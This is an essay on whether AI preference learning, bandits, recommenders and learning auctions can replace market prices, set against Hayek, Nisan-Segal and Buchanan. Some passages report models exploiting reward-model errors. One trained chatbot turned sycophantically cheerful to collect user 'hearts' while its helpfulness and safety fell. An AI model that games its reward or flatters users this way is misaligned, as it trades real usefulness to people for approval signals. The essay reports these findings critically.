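| Offline | Before training began | 53.2% |
| Semi-online | Again after every 10 updates | 81.6% |
| Online | Again after every update | 83.1% |

The reward model stayed the same throughout, so the rise from 53.2% to 83.1% required no new human judgements. This is a point in favour of the stored judgements, which were much more useful when applied to the answers the model was currently writing.

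In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had found the same pattern on four sets of comparisons. Both kinds of training started from the same human choices, but online training reached a higher peak on every set. With either kind, quality eventually fell if training continued for too long, which is consistent with the model exploiting errors in the scores. Tang and colleagues tested whether the gap arose because the offline data covered too few kinds of answer or because its answers were too low in quality, and neither explanation was convincing. Offline training improved when the stored answers resembled what the model wrote at the start. Coverage matters in theory, but it may not be the main reason for the gap in practice.

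Online training can also do worse than offline training if the new answers are judged poorly. In *CroCo* (2026), which trained a model on Danish tasks, offline training improved the model's score by about 0.6, while online training left it within 0.2 of where it had started. The researchers attribute this to the reward model's biases, which fed back into training as the model kept adjusting its answers to get higher scores from it.

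Getting people to judge the new answers is more expensive. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that early chatbot developers often did this every week, giving crowdworkers the latest model to talk to and collecting their comparisons. The developers of Llama 2 began with 1.5 million existing comparisons and kept using them alongside the new ones. Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that crowdworkers clearly preferred models trained with new comparisons to models trained only on the original set. The researchers expected the newer models to supply more pairs of very good answers, which a reward model needs to distinguish good answers from excellent ones.

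In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) found that an offline method needed more than 200,000 choices between answers to match what their best method achieved with fewer than 20,000. The offline method used choices between the starting model's answers, while the best method updated both the reward model and the chatbot after every 64 choices. They also projected that their best method would eventually achieve with a million choices what the offline method would need a billion to match, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

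The experiment simulated people's choices with a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulation generated choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, which the learner also assumed. The tenfold saving is good evidence that a learner benefits from choosing its comparisons as it goes, but the saving could be smaller with real people, who can get bored or change their minds.

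### Choosing the most informative question

Much of the saving came from choosing which pair of answers to ask about. Asghari and colleagues' chatbot wrote 16 answers to each request. The researchers added 100 small variants to the reward model, each predicting which answer in a pair a person would choose, and asked about the pair on which these predictions varied most.

Choosing a pair because the variants disagree about it is different from choosing the pair whose outcome is hardest to guess. If all 100 variants predict a 50% chance, the person probably has no preference, and the answer will be nearly random. If half the variants predict 90% and the other half 10%, the answer shows which half is closer to the truth. In one example, the task was to classify a comment's sentiment. A comparison of "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would have given the learner almost no information, so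 the learner selected "positive" and "Neutral" instead.

The same idea works for finding out what one person likes. In *BED-LLM* (2025), a language model questioned 200 simulated users about films, choosing each question based on how much information the answer was expected to provide. The users rated its recommendations higher than those of a model that was only told to ask questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes several related systems, including GATE, which holds an open-ended conversation to find out what a user wants.

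Stored data can make such questions more efficient. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a method for an assistant that can ask a new user only a fixed number of questions. The method first learns from other people's data which preferences tend to go together. If most readers who enjoy one detective novelist also enjoy another, asking about both would waste a question. The assistant then updates its guess about the new user's preferences after each reply. The questions still have to fit the task, because someone may want rigorous derivations in mathematics but intuitive explanations in biology.

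None of this requires a sale. People's answers may still show hypothetical bias, but a system can also learn from what people do with the options it gives them.

### Bandits, A/B tests and recommenders

A *bandit algorithm* repeatedly chooses among options and learns their value by trying them. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. The algorithm has to balance using the option that has done best so far against trying others that might be better.

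Suppose a free library can recommend either crime novels or poetry at the top of its website, and it counts a success whenever a visitor borrows one of the recommended books. A well-known rule called UCB1 gives each option its average success rate plus a bonus for being little tried. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) gives the formula, in which *n* is the total number of trials and *n*ⱼ is the number for option *j*:

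average + √(2 ln *n* / *n*ⱼ)

After 100 visitors, the figures might be:

| | Times shown | Books borrowed | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 80 | 48 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Poetry | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.18 |

Crime has the better average, but the next visitor sees poetry, because 20 trials are too few to rule out that poetry is more popular. If about half the visitors keep borrowing the poetry, its bonus shrinks, and the algorithm switches back to crime after roughly 30 more showings. It will try poetry again later, since an option's bonus slowly grows while it isn't being shown. The rule makes sense, as *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains, because an option has a high total either when it has done well or when little is known about it, and both are reasons to try it.

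A library that always recommended whichever subject had the better average might drop poetry after two visitors happened to dislike it, and never show it again. Its records would then contain thousands of loans but almost no evidence about poetry, and no later analysis could fill that gap. The bandit gathers this evidence, but it has to show some visitors a subject they like less. UCB1 also assumes that average tastes stay the same. If a poet suddenly became fashionable, the algorithm would adjust slowly, because it counts old visits as much as recent ones.

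An A/B test is simpler because the company compares its groups only at the end. The company assigns people to versions at random, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to the product rather than to who used each version.

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer they like, though they do so for only about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on past hearts, then trained two versions of the chatbot to get more of them, one with a small weight on hearts and one with a larger weight. In a live A/B test with at least a million requests per version, the share of messages that received a heart rose by 9.7% with the small weight and 28% with the larger one.

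The most visible change was that the chatbot became more cheerful. As training put more weight on hearts, its helpfulness and safety scores fell, and with too much weight it started ending conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The hearts were live choices by real users, but the chatbot still learned to collect them without necessarily becoming more useful. Users who gave a larger share of hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot a week later, but this is only a correlation.

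Han and colleagues also found strong evidence that preferences can be learned from stored data. They used the reward model to score ten successive versions of the chatbot, none of which had been trained to earn hearts, on a fixed set of 10,000 requests. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts each version produced in live tests. So past reactions predicted quite accurately how people would react to chatbots they had not yet used. However, the versions were probably similar to each other. Han and colleagues also warn that slower signals, such as whether users come back, are much harder to predict.

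Recommenders can also skip the reward model and learn directly from what users do. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods in a live test of a video recommender. Watch time rose by 0.61% with direct feedback and by 0.54% with a reward model, a small difference. By Kleinberg and colleagues' argument about party hosts and crisps, extra watch time may not be what users want. Live feedback shows how people respond to a change much more reliably than it shows whether the change was good for them. The system may also change what users want while measuring it.

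### Keeping up with one person

A/B tests mostly measure groups. An assistant that has talked to someone for months has a detailed record of one person, but it has to detect when their preferences change.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often people's preferences change after events in their lives. Over 13 weeks, 160 people described events they had planned, such as trying something new, and rated six preferences that they thought each event might affect. They rated the same preferences again about two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Rothbard objected that rankings need not last, and some clearly do change within two weeks. But shifts this large followed fewer than one event in five, even though people had picked preferences that were likely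 to be affected. Some of the changes may also have come from people using the scale inconsistently.

The researchers then generated six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a woman who likes Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and comes to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. The model being tested receives the whole history and has to pick which of five replies she would like best. One of the wrong replies fits her old preference.

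Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models, at 52.8%. Ten models scored below 20%, the score expected from guessing. To make the test hard, the researchers removed every question that any of five models could answer without the history. When they relaxed this rule, average accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points.

All 25 models chose the outdated reply more often than they would have if their mistakes had been evenly spread. The effect was fairly small. Outdated replies made up 29.2% of wrong answers, against an expected 25%. The models were also only 2.7 points less accurate on preferences that had changed than on those that had not. So they have trouble detecting changes, but more trouble inferring what someone likes from a long history.

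Newer models' accuracy varies widely. On 200 questions about changed preferences, Gemini 4 Argon got 63.5% right and GPT-6 Astra 28.5%. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help, so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised Gemini's accuracy by 11 percentage points and GPT's by 22. Search tools that picked out the ten passages most similar to the question reduced accuracy for all five models tested with them, because the tools miss relevant conversations that don't resemble the question, such as one about a promotion when the question is about style.

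People found the inference easier when given the key facts. Three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, and at least two picked the intended new preference on 87% of 60 questions. But the software had assigned the intended answers. A real chief executive might go on enjoying Socratic discussion, and Li and colleagues' survey suggests that most events do not cause large changes in preferences. An assistant that always inferred a change from a new job would often be wrong. It would do better to ask the user, whose reply could supply the sentence that helped the models so much.

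*AlpsBench* (2026) found similar problems in real conversations between people and chatbots. Models had trouble with information that users only implied and with preferences that shifted over time. *P-ContextBench* (2026) describes an earlier test in which models had difficulty following changes even in explicit preferences. These results support Pirrong's doubt about learning preferences that may change from day to day, but only for models that answer from a record and cannot ask him questions.

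### Does AI only look backward?

Boettke and Tupy made a complaint about past data in Human Progress' *AI Can't Replace Free Markets*. Boettke returned to it in 2026, writing in the Montreal Economic Institute's *No matter how good AI gets, it won't beat markets* that AI "can only look backward to find data".

This fairly describes a system trained on a frozen dataset. A reward model that has seen only short answers cannot learn how people rate long ones, and an assistant that never asks about a promotion has to guess what the promotion changed. Stored data can still be useful, as the 0.95 correlation for Meta's chatbot shows.

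A system that can ask or experiment does not learn only from stored data. If a library's algorithm has no data on whether the next visitor will borrow poetry, it can show her some and record whether she borrows it, which creates evidence that did not exist before. Prices record past choices too, so the important question is whether the learner can get more of the evidence it lacks. Boettke and Giguère praise entrepreneurs for learning this way, by testing ideas and finding out which ones fail.

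They would answer that entrepreneurs lose money when they are wrong, which gives a shop a reason to run good experiments that a planning office might lack. But this argument is about the learner's incentives, and the visitor's choice is equally informative whether or not the library makes a profit. Boettke's other example is harder to answer. He argues that no algorithm could have predicted the market for social-media influencers twenty years ago, and a bandit algorithm could not have discovered it either, because it can only test options someone has given it.

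Live feedback also does not show how much money a preference is worth to someone unless they have to give something up. The library can learn from clicks that two visitors both prefer crime novels to poetry. But if both want its only copy of a new thriller, their clicks will not show which visitor would give up more to read it first.

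## What prices communicate and whether it can be gathered another way

If the library auctioned the first loan of its new thriller, the bids would show which visitor would pay more to read it first. Market prices settle competing claims like these among people who never meet. They also depend on what else people could make with the same materials and labour, which no amount of data about readers' tastes would show.

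### Hayek's argument step by step

Hayek began his 1945 essay by granting the planner a great deal. If one mind knew everyone's preferences and all the available means, finding the best use of those means would be a matter of logic. He denied that anyone could be in that position. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, sets out the argument as five conditions:

1. The relevant facts are scattered among many people.
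2. Many of them concern particular circumstances of time and place, and are often hard to put into words.
3. They keep changing, so a planner has to react quickly as well as collect them.
4. Prices compress what matters about scarcity and demand, so people who know little about the whole economy can still make compatible decisions.
5. Prices can do this only where there is competition and private property.

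A computer can easily collect facts that are scattered among many people. A supermarket chain, for example, can store what each of its millions of shoppers bought last week. Hayek also described knowledge that is harder to collect, such as that of a shipper who fills half-empty steamers or someone who knows of a machine standing idle. He argued that such knowledge cannot enter statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in location or quality. This argument is weaker now than it was in 1945, because a database can list every half-empty ship separately and update the list every hour, though somebody still has to notice the empty space and report it.

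The third condition explains why a good dataset goes out of date. Hayek wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". National totals may look steady only because managers make small adjustments every day, such as finding another supplier when the usual one fails to deliver. He concluded that decisions should be left to the "man on the spot", who sees the change first.

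That person knows little about the rest of the economy, however, and prices supply some of the missing information. Suppose tin becomes scarcer, either because someone finds a new use for it or because one source disappears, and its price rises. Firms that use tin don't need to know the cause to use less of it or switch to substitutes. The prices of those substitutes then rise too, and the effect spreads to people who have never heard of the original event.

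The example shows how little each person needs to know, but it doesn't show that the number has to come from a market. Hayek himself wrote that even a single mind with all the data would need numbers of this kind to avoid re-solving the whole problem after every small change. Lange wanted a planning board to set them by trial and error. The fifth condition is about whether people would respond to these numbers. A factory has much less reason to save tin if its budget rises with the price than if it pays for the tin itself.

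### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

The owner of an idle machine could say it was idle if someone asked. Polanyi was interested in a harder case, where "we can know more than we can tell". The Cosmos Institute gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to describe the tiny steering corrections they make.

In the same essay, the bank manager takes in the borrower's posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he has changed since their last meeting as a single impression. To the objection that a bank could train a model on video, audio and body signals until it reached the same verdicts, the essay responds that the manager also takes part in the meeting, so her tone and questions affect what she learns, and that she will suffer if the loan goes bad. The essay acknowledges that an AI system might develop its own way of probing and be trained to act as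 if it had something to lose, but argues that this is unlikely to match her judgement, because she has to balance her reputation, the relationship and the bank's rules without reducing them to one measure.

A bank could test this by having the manager and the model assess the same applicants and comparing how many loans go bad. The essay includes no such comparison. A model can still learn from judgements the manager can't explain, because the manager's decisions leave a record. Similarly, someone who can't say why she likes a song still plays it again. Polanyi's point is therefore a stronger objection to surveys than to learning from what people do.

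Prices do not pass on what the manager senses either. An outsider who sees the interest rate she charges can tell at most that she thinks the loan is risky. A market uses her knowledge by letting her decide, so tacit knowledge is mainly an argument for local decisions. Prices help her decide by showing what else the bank could do with the money.

### Wants are only part of a price

Suppose four firms could each use a tonne of tin. Based on what their customers would pay, a tonne is worth $900 to a solder maker, $700 to a canning firm, $500 to a maker of pewter mugs and $300 to a toy maker. If there are three tonnes, any price between $300 and $500 leaves out only the toy maker. If a mine then floods and one tonne is lost, the price has to rise to between $500 and $700, which leaves out the mug maker too.

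As with the extra concert ticket, nobody's tastes have changed. An AI that knew exactly how much everyone liked pewter mugs still wouldn't know that mug production should stop. It would also need to know about the flood, how much tin each product takes and whether the solder maker could use something else.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that when consumers value consumer goods, they automatically value the means of producing them. Hayek replied that they don't, because the value of those means also depends on supply. Only someone who knew all the facts at once could work out those values, and he thought it was a mistake to assume that anyone did.

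Like Mises's argument about production goods, this one counts against planning an economy from predicted tastes but not against predicting them. A price on its own is also poor evidence of what people want. When the price of tin rises, the cause might be a new fashion for pewter or a flooded mine. Firms can conveniently respond to the price without knowing which, but a learner needs to know the cause to tell whether preferences have changed.

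### Finding prices without a market

Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure that always finds an efficient allocation must also find prices. An allocation is *efficient* if it has the highest total value, measured in money. In their model, each person knows only their own valuations, everyone answers truthfully, and the procedure can include any questions.

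They proved that anyone who saw the answers could work out prices that *support* the allocation, meaning that at those prices nobody would prefer a different bundle and no other allocation would bring in more revenue.

An official has one painting to give to either Lena or Marc, and asks each whether it is worth at least $50 to them. Lena says yes, Marc says no, and the official gives her the painting. The official can also infer from their answers a supporting price of $50, at which Lena would buy the painting and Marc would not, even though nobody has mentioned a sale. If both had said yes, the official would not know who should get the painting or what price would separate them.

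The general proof is similar. When the questions end, each person's answers may still fit several valuations. For every bundle she didn't get, the proof sets the difference between its price and the price of her own bundle to the most by which she might still value it above her own. She then has no reason to switch. Because the allocation must be efficient for every combination of valuations that fits the answers, including the least favourable one, no other allocation brings in more revenue at these prices.

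In a chapter on the general result, Segal describes it as formalising Hayek's insight about prices. The result supports Hayek on one point, because a procedure that always finds the best allocation must uncover the information that supporting prices contain. But the proof does not require competition, trade or payment, so collecting answers to the right questions on a central computer would uncover the prices too.

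These prices may also be very different from shop prices. Suppose a street market has two neighbouring stalls to let, A and B. Jana needs both for her puppet theatre, so the pair is worth $10 to her and either stall alone is worth nothing. Karl sells jam and needs only one stall, so either stall is worth $6 to him, and the pair is worth no more than that.

| | Worth to Jana | Worth to Karl | Price for Jana | Price for Karl |
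|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stall A only** | $0 | $6 | $1 | $7 |
| **Stall B only** | $0 | $6 | $1 | $7 |
| **Both stalls** | $10 | $6 | $9 | $7 |

The best allocation gives both stalls to Jana, for a total value of $10. No other allocation is worth more than $6. But no pair of single-stall prices would lead the buyers to choose the best allocation. Karl will want a stall unless each costs at least $6, but then the pair costs at least $12, and Jana will pay only $10.

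Adding a package price is not enough if Jana and Karl face the same price list. Each stall must still cost at least $6, so renting them out separately at the listed prices would bring in at least $12, more than Jana would pay for both. The prices in the last two columns work because they differ from person to person. Jana gains $1 by taking both stalls, and Karl prefers to take none. The organiser receives $9, compared with $8 if the stalls were split and $7 if Karl took both.

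In this case a market with one price per stall cannot lead to the best allocation, while an organiser who asks about packages can find it. The organiser still needs honest answers, and Nisan and Segal show that payments can encourage them. One method charges each person the value that the others lose because she takes part. Jana would pay $6, the value Karl would have had without her. If Karl claimed a stall was worth $11 to him, he would win it but pay $10, the value Jana lost, for something worth $6 to him. He does better by answering honestly, as Ivan did in the lamp lottery.

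### How predictions can save questions

Two stalls can make three packages: A, B and both. *L* different items can make 2^*L* − 1 packages, which is more than a billion for 30 items and about 1.1 trillion for 40. Nisan and Segal proved that if people might value the packages in any way, a procedure that always finds the best allocation sometimes needs at least as much communication as describing one person's valuations in full.

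Accepting less than the highest possible value does not greatly reduce the amount of information bidders must send. With two bidders, an auctioneer can always secure at least half of that value by selling everything as one lot to the higher bidder. To guarantee more than half with 40 items, the bidders might have to send about 16 gigabytes of data, which would take a typist 164 years to enter. A faster computer would not remove this obstacle, because the information would still have to come from the bidders.

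But these results are about guarantees for every possible set of valuations, and real tastes are less varied. If all the items are substitutes, so that a rise in one item's price never makes people want less of another, one price per item is enough and an auctioneer can find the prices fairly quickly. Jana's stalls are not substitutes, since she has no use for one without the other.

Predictions can narrow the possibilities in the same way. Suppose the street market has 40 stalls in a row, and years of bookings show that traders only ever want up to three neighbouring stalls. The organiser then has 117 packages to consider instead of 1.1 trillion. If the records also show that Jana only ever books pairs, the organiser can ask her about even fewer packages. Nisan and Segal note that, in the extreme case, someone who already knows all the valuations can choose the best allocation with no communication.

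The saving depends on the predictions being right. If a trader wants four stalls this year, an organiser who never asks about groups of four will miss it. Some patterns of tastes would still need enormous communication on average, though Nisan and Segal do not claim that those patterns are realistic. So the theorem does not determine how far AI can reduce the need to ask. That depends on how predictable people are, which only experiments can show.

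### Auctions that learn what to ask

Governments already face this problem when they sell radio spectrum to phone companies, because a licence may be worth more to a company that also wins the neighbouring ones. Many have used the *combinatorial clock auction*, which raised more than $20 billion between 2012 and 2014. In each round, the auctioneer announces a price for each licence, bidders name the package they want at those prices, and the auctioneer then raises the price of any licence that too many bidders want. A large auction can take more than 100 rounds.

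Researchers have tried to reduce the number of rounds by having a machine-learning system choose the questions for bidders. These can be *price questions*, such as "which package would you buy at these prices?", or *value questions*, such as "how much is this package worth to you?" The design in *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) used only value questions and beat the clock auction in simulations. *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) returned to price questions, which existing auctions use, and also beat the clock auction, in far fewer rounds.

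Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues (2024), in *Prices, Bids, Values*, combined price questions with value questions. In their auction, each bidder answers 40 price questions, and a neural network trained on the answers estimates what every package is worth to that bidder. After some ordinary clock rounds, the auction uses these estimates to find the prices most likely to match supply and demand. Bidders then answer up to 60 value questions, mostly about the packages they would get in the allocation that looks best so far. The table gives the share of the highest possible value that each design lost in two simulations, one modelled on Canada's 2014 spectrum auction.

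| Design | Questions per bidder | Loss, Canadian model | Loss, model with local synergies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock auction | 100 price | 7.53% | 17.44% |
| Learning, price questions only | 100 price | 6.94% | 8.36% |
| Learning, value questions only | 100 value | 7.77% | 0.39% |
| Learning, both kinds | 40 price, 60 value | 4.81% | 0.04% |

In the Canadian model, the combined design beat the final result of the value-only design after 54 questions and that of the price-only design after 74. Soumalias and colleagues estimate that two percentage points would have been worth more than $100 million in the real auction.

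Price questions helped more at the start and value questions later. Results were up to five percentage points worse when the value questions came first. At the start the system doesn't know which packages matter to a bidder, so a value question about a random package is probably wasted. A price question makes the bidder search through all the packages and name the best, but her answer only sets limits on what the packages are worth to her. Soumalias and colleagues proved that in some auctions no number of price questions can guarantee much more than half of the possible value, even if bidders also state the value of every package they asked for.

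An auction that switches from price questions to value questions must choose the first value question carefully. After a price question, the auction credits a bidder with only the price of the package she asked for, which may be far below its value to her. If the first value question is about another package, that package can look better simply because it is credited at its full value. In the Canadian model, this mistake reduced efficiency by 7.3 percentage points, and the system needed 20 more value questions to recover. The auction can avoid this by first asking each bidder the value of the package that her price answers would have won her.

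An auctioneer can also choose a price because the bids it draws will help in choosing the next one. *Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small test in which two bidders want one item. Their values are 2 and 1, 4 and 3, or 6 and 5, with probabilities of 25%, 35% and 40%. The auction ends when exactly one of them wants the item at the announced price. If the auctioneer tries the most likely pair of values first, at a price of 5, and then the next most likely, the auction takes 1.85 rounds on average. A first price of 3 is less likely to end the auction at once, but if it fails, the bids show whether to raise or lower the price. The average falls to 1.65 rounds, which is what the paper's system achieved after training.

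Ordinary language can save questions too. In Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, a language model represents each bidder and reports to the auctioneer. If a shopper says that he likes only red fruit, the model can draw conclusions about many packages at once. The researchers ran auctions of six items, such as jams or electric scooters, and counted how many exchanges each bidder needed before the auction reached 75% of the highest possible value:

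- The classical method, which asks only structured questions, needed ten.
- A language model that asked the same kinds of question, but also estimated the value of packages it hadn't asked about, needed four.
- Adding one open-ended question at the start reduced this to two.

A language model that asked structured questions without estimating the other values did about as well as the classical method, so most of the gain came from the estimates. The classical method was better at learning the bidders' valuations completely, which took it about ten fewer exchanges than a hybrid that began with the language model.

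*LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) applied the idea to problems such as allocating university courses, where students do not pay for places. One free-text description from each student made the allocation up to 20% more efficient in realistic scenarios.

All these results come from simulations. Huang and colleagues used the same language model, GPT-4o mini, to play the bidders and to represent them, which probably made the bidders easier to understand. They also assumed everyone was truthful. Real companies may not know what a licence is worth to them, or may hide it.

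The designs also rely on predictions less than their names suggest. In the auction by Soumalias and colleagues, neural networks choose the questions, but only the bidders' own answers determine who wins what. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) uses the same approach for trades between financial institutions. A bad prediction may therefore waste a question, but it cannot give someone a package based on a value they never reported. These systems are good evidence that AI can gather dispersed preferences with fewer questions, but not that it can do so without live answers.

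### Moving local knowledge to headquarters

Bidders in these auctions are at least trying to report what they know. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model of a firm, AI can take over local knowledge. Until it does, local ownership works better because it encourages people to work harder. A café manager who owns the ovens can still earn something if she falls out with headquarters, so she has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes.

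Once AI makes her knowledge transferable, the better form of ownership depends on two numbers. *λ* is how many times more productive a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates both cafés. *α* is the share of the value of that effort, compared with working alongside headquarters, that she could achieve on her own. Central ownership is certain to be better if

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

If she could achieve a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as productive. A second version has *N* similar managers and a headquarters that can process information about only *K* of their cafés. The condition becomes

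*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten managers and the same *α*, the threshold falls from about 2.5 to about 1.2 if headquarters can handle all ten cafés instead of five. AI can therefore favour central control by processing more information as well as by making knowledge transferable.

A much older example is Mrs. Fields Cookies, which used a central computer system in the 1980s to forecast customer traffic and tell shops when to mix dough, which cookies to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use it as evidence that information technology can move decisions away from managers. But like Walmart, the company still sold its goods for a price, so the example shows central control inside a market.

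Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the tacit knowledge is often at headquarters. Staff at a restaurant chain's head office know about marketing and supply chains, while a manual already covers much of what the local branch does. If AI makes the head office's skills transferable, an independent restaurant could forecast demand and manage its stock as well as a chain, and would have less reason to join one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that knowledge can move this way, but expect central control to prevail where the gains from coordination are large. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of a firm can support sweeping conclusions about socialism. By the same reasoning, he says, AI might bring a new era of entrepreneurial capitalism.

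Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that machines may always struggle to learn human preferences perfectly, especially unusual ones, though they expect the gap to shrink.

The model also assumes that the knowledge already exists. Each manager starts with an "information asset", and the question is who should hold it. Managers can put effort into learning about local tastes, but the model leaves out how they learn what customers want and whether they could do so without selling anything. If competition creates some of that knowledge, as Hayek argued in a 1968 lecture, headquarters cannot collect it in advance. The model is therefore relevant to the claim that knowledge is dispersed, but not to the claim that market competition helps create it.

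### What prices leave out

Any substitute for prices should be judged against what real prices convey, and real prices leave out a good deal. In *The Epistemic Seduction of Markets*, published in Raven Magazine, the philosopher Lisa Herzog argues that wants affect prices only when there is money behind them, so "those with less money count for less in the market's information processing".

Suppose Nora and Omar both want the library's thriller. Nora has $1,000 to spare this month, is mildly curious and bids $15. Omar has $20 to spare, has waited a year for the book and bids $10. An auction gives the book to Nora, and so would any procedure that was efficient in Nisan and Segal's sense, because they measure value by willingness to pay. The spectrum simulations use the same measure, so a loss of 0.04% means that the auction nearly maximised the total amount bidders were willing to pay for what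 they won. It does not show whether the goods went to those who needed them most.

A survey could record that Omar has been waiting for a year. But to use that information, the library would have to compare how strongly two people want something, which their separate rankings do not show. The library could instead give both visitors the same number of tokens to bid with, as some food banks bid for donated food in a currency of their own. That removes the effect of wealth while still making people give something up, but someone has to decide how many tokens each person gets.

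Prices can also leave out harm to people who take no part in the trade. Herzog's example is cheap flights, whose fares do not cover the damage from carbon dioxide. Suppose a seat costs the airline $50, is worth $70 to the passenger and causes $40 of damage to other people. At a fare of $60, the airline and the passenger each gain $10, but other people lose $40, so the net loss is $20. Learning the passenger's preferences better would not correct this. A $40 tax would, because the passenger would no longer buy the seat, but a government would first have to estimate the damage. An AI system that asked only customers what they wanted would also leave out this harm. It could ask the other people affected too, but not future generations.

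Knowledge about harm may not reach the people who need it, even within a company. Gogoll describes a software developer who knows that a system keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer sees this as a technical detail, and the managers who might recognise a privacy problem never hear about it. No price change alerts them to the problem, as a rise in the price of tin would alert buyers to a shortage.

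Buyers also need information that prices do not contain. When Herzog needed a dental bridge after a bicycle accident, she spent hours reading reviews and ringing clinics because she could not tell from the prices which dentists were competent. Professional exams, hygiene inspections and labels spare consumers much of this research. In Britain, red, amber and green labels show how much sugar a food contains. Such a label would have shown Fay how much sugar was in her cereal bar, which she could not learn from its price. Herzog concludes that the argument from knowledge supports careful regulation of markets, and she does not suggest that the planned economies of eastern Europe did better.

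## Whether preferences exist before people trade

The sugar in Fay's cereal bar is there before anyone measures it, so a label can list the amount. Surveys, receipts and auctions can reveal what people want in the same way only if those wants already exist. According to the formation claim, at least some wants don't exist beforehand, because people form them by choosing and trading.

Discovering a preference and forming one can look identical to an observer. Suppose Priya tries durian for the first time at a market stall and then buys it every week. She may have discovered a preference, if she would have liked durian whenever and however she first tasted it. Or she may like it because the first piece was expensive and her friends were enjoying theirs, in which case the circumstances of the purchase helped form the preference.

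To test whether people discover settled preferences or form new ones, an experimenter can randomly divide similar people into groups and introduce each group to the same good in a different way, without giving any group better information about it. The groups should end up valuing the good about equally if people are discovering settled preferences, but their valuations should stay different if the introduction forms the preference. A forecaster who knew how each group was introduced to the good might predict the result in both cases, so a newly formed preference can still be predictable.

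### Competition as discovery

In a 1968 lecture, published in English in 2002 as *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek described competition as a way of finding out facts that would otherwise stay unknown or unused. He argued that nobody would hold a race if everyone knew the winner beforehand. He thought economists were wrong to start from a given list of scarce goods, because people discover only through competition which things are goods and how valuable they are. In his view, much of what people know is an ability to spot opportunities. They can use it only once they learn from the market what others want, so they could not report it to a government office in advance.

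Most of this is about discovering what already exists, as a race shows who is fastest without making her fast. Hayek came closer to the claim that trading forms preferences when he described supply and demand curves as results of competition rather than data that exist before it. Irwin and Yuengert (2016), in *The Laboratory as a Discovery Process?*, also attribute to him the view that preferences evolve, which makes it hard to say whether an economy has become more efficient over time.

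Hayek also argued that nobody can verify the merits of competition in the cases where they matter. Only an observer who already knows the facts that competition is supposed to uncover can tell how many it has missed, and the result of such a test would be of little interest. People can only check whether societies that use competition uncover more of these facts than others, and he thought history showed emphatically that they do.

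This is a good reason not to ask what share of all discoverable facts a market finds. But if researchers can compare societies without a complete list of the facts, they can also compare a market with another method, for example by using each to forecast next year's demand and checking the forecasts a year later. Hayek wanted people to judge markets against methods they could use. He conceded that an economy could produce more if all the knowledge that anyone had or could acquire were in one computer, but he rejected the comparison because nobody knew how to achieve that. Tests like the demand forecast could show how close an AI system can come.

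The experimental economist Vernon Smith found it "astounding" that Hayek saw so little use in laboratory tests. Smith had given participants private values for an imaginary good and let them trade by calling out bids and offers. No participant knew anyone else's values, yet the trading produced efficient results. *Discovery processes, science, and 'knowledge–how'* (Smith, 2015) returns to the link between Hayek's ideas about competition and market experiments from the 1960s on.

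Irwin and Yuengert reply that Smith changed Hayek's claim. Hayek wrote about facts that no single mind can know, but in the laboratory the experimenter knows them all. This difference matters even more for the claim that trading forms preferences, because an experimenter who tells people what a good is worth to them has fixed their preferences before trading starts. Such experiments can show that a market gathers scattered values, but not whether it creates them.

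### Buchanan's all-knowing designer

The boldest version of the formation claim fills about a page. Buchanan, in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), objected to a common way of praising markets, which is to say that their results look like the work of an all-knowing designer. He thought this conceded too much. If a designer who knew everyone's utility function could produce the same results by decree, the market's only advantage would be that it needs less information. Buchanan argued that even an all-knowing designer could not do it. His argument has four premises:

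1. People do not bring complete utility functions to the market. The functions that economists fit to their choices afterwards arise in the course of choosing.
2. People therefore do not know what they will choose until they enter the process.
3. If anyone could know a choice in advance, it would not be free.
4. People choose freely.

He concluded that nobody could know the choices beforehand, and so nobody could duplicate the results of voluntary trade.

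The second premise does not support this conclusion by itself, because other people may be able to predict a choice before the chooser knows what it will be. When Quentin sits down in a restaurant, he has no idea what he will order, and he makes up his mind only while reading the menu. His wife knows he will have the fish because she has watched him read many menus and knows how he chooses.

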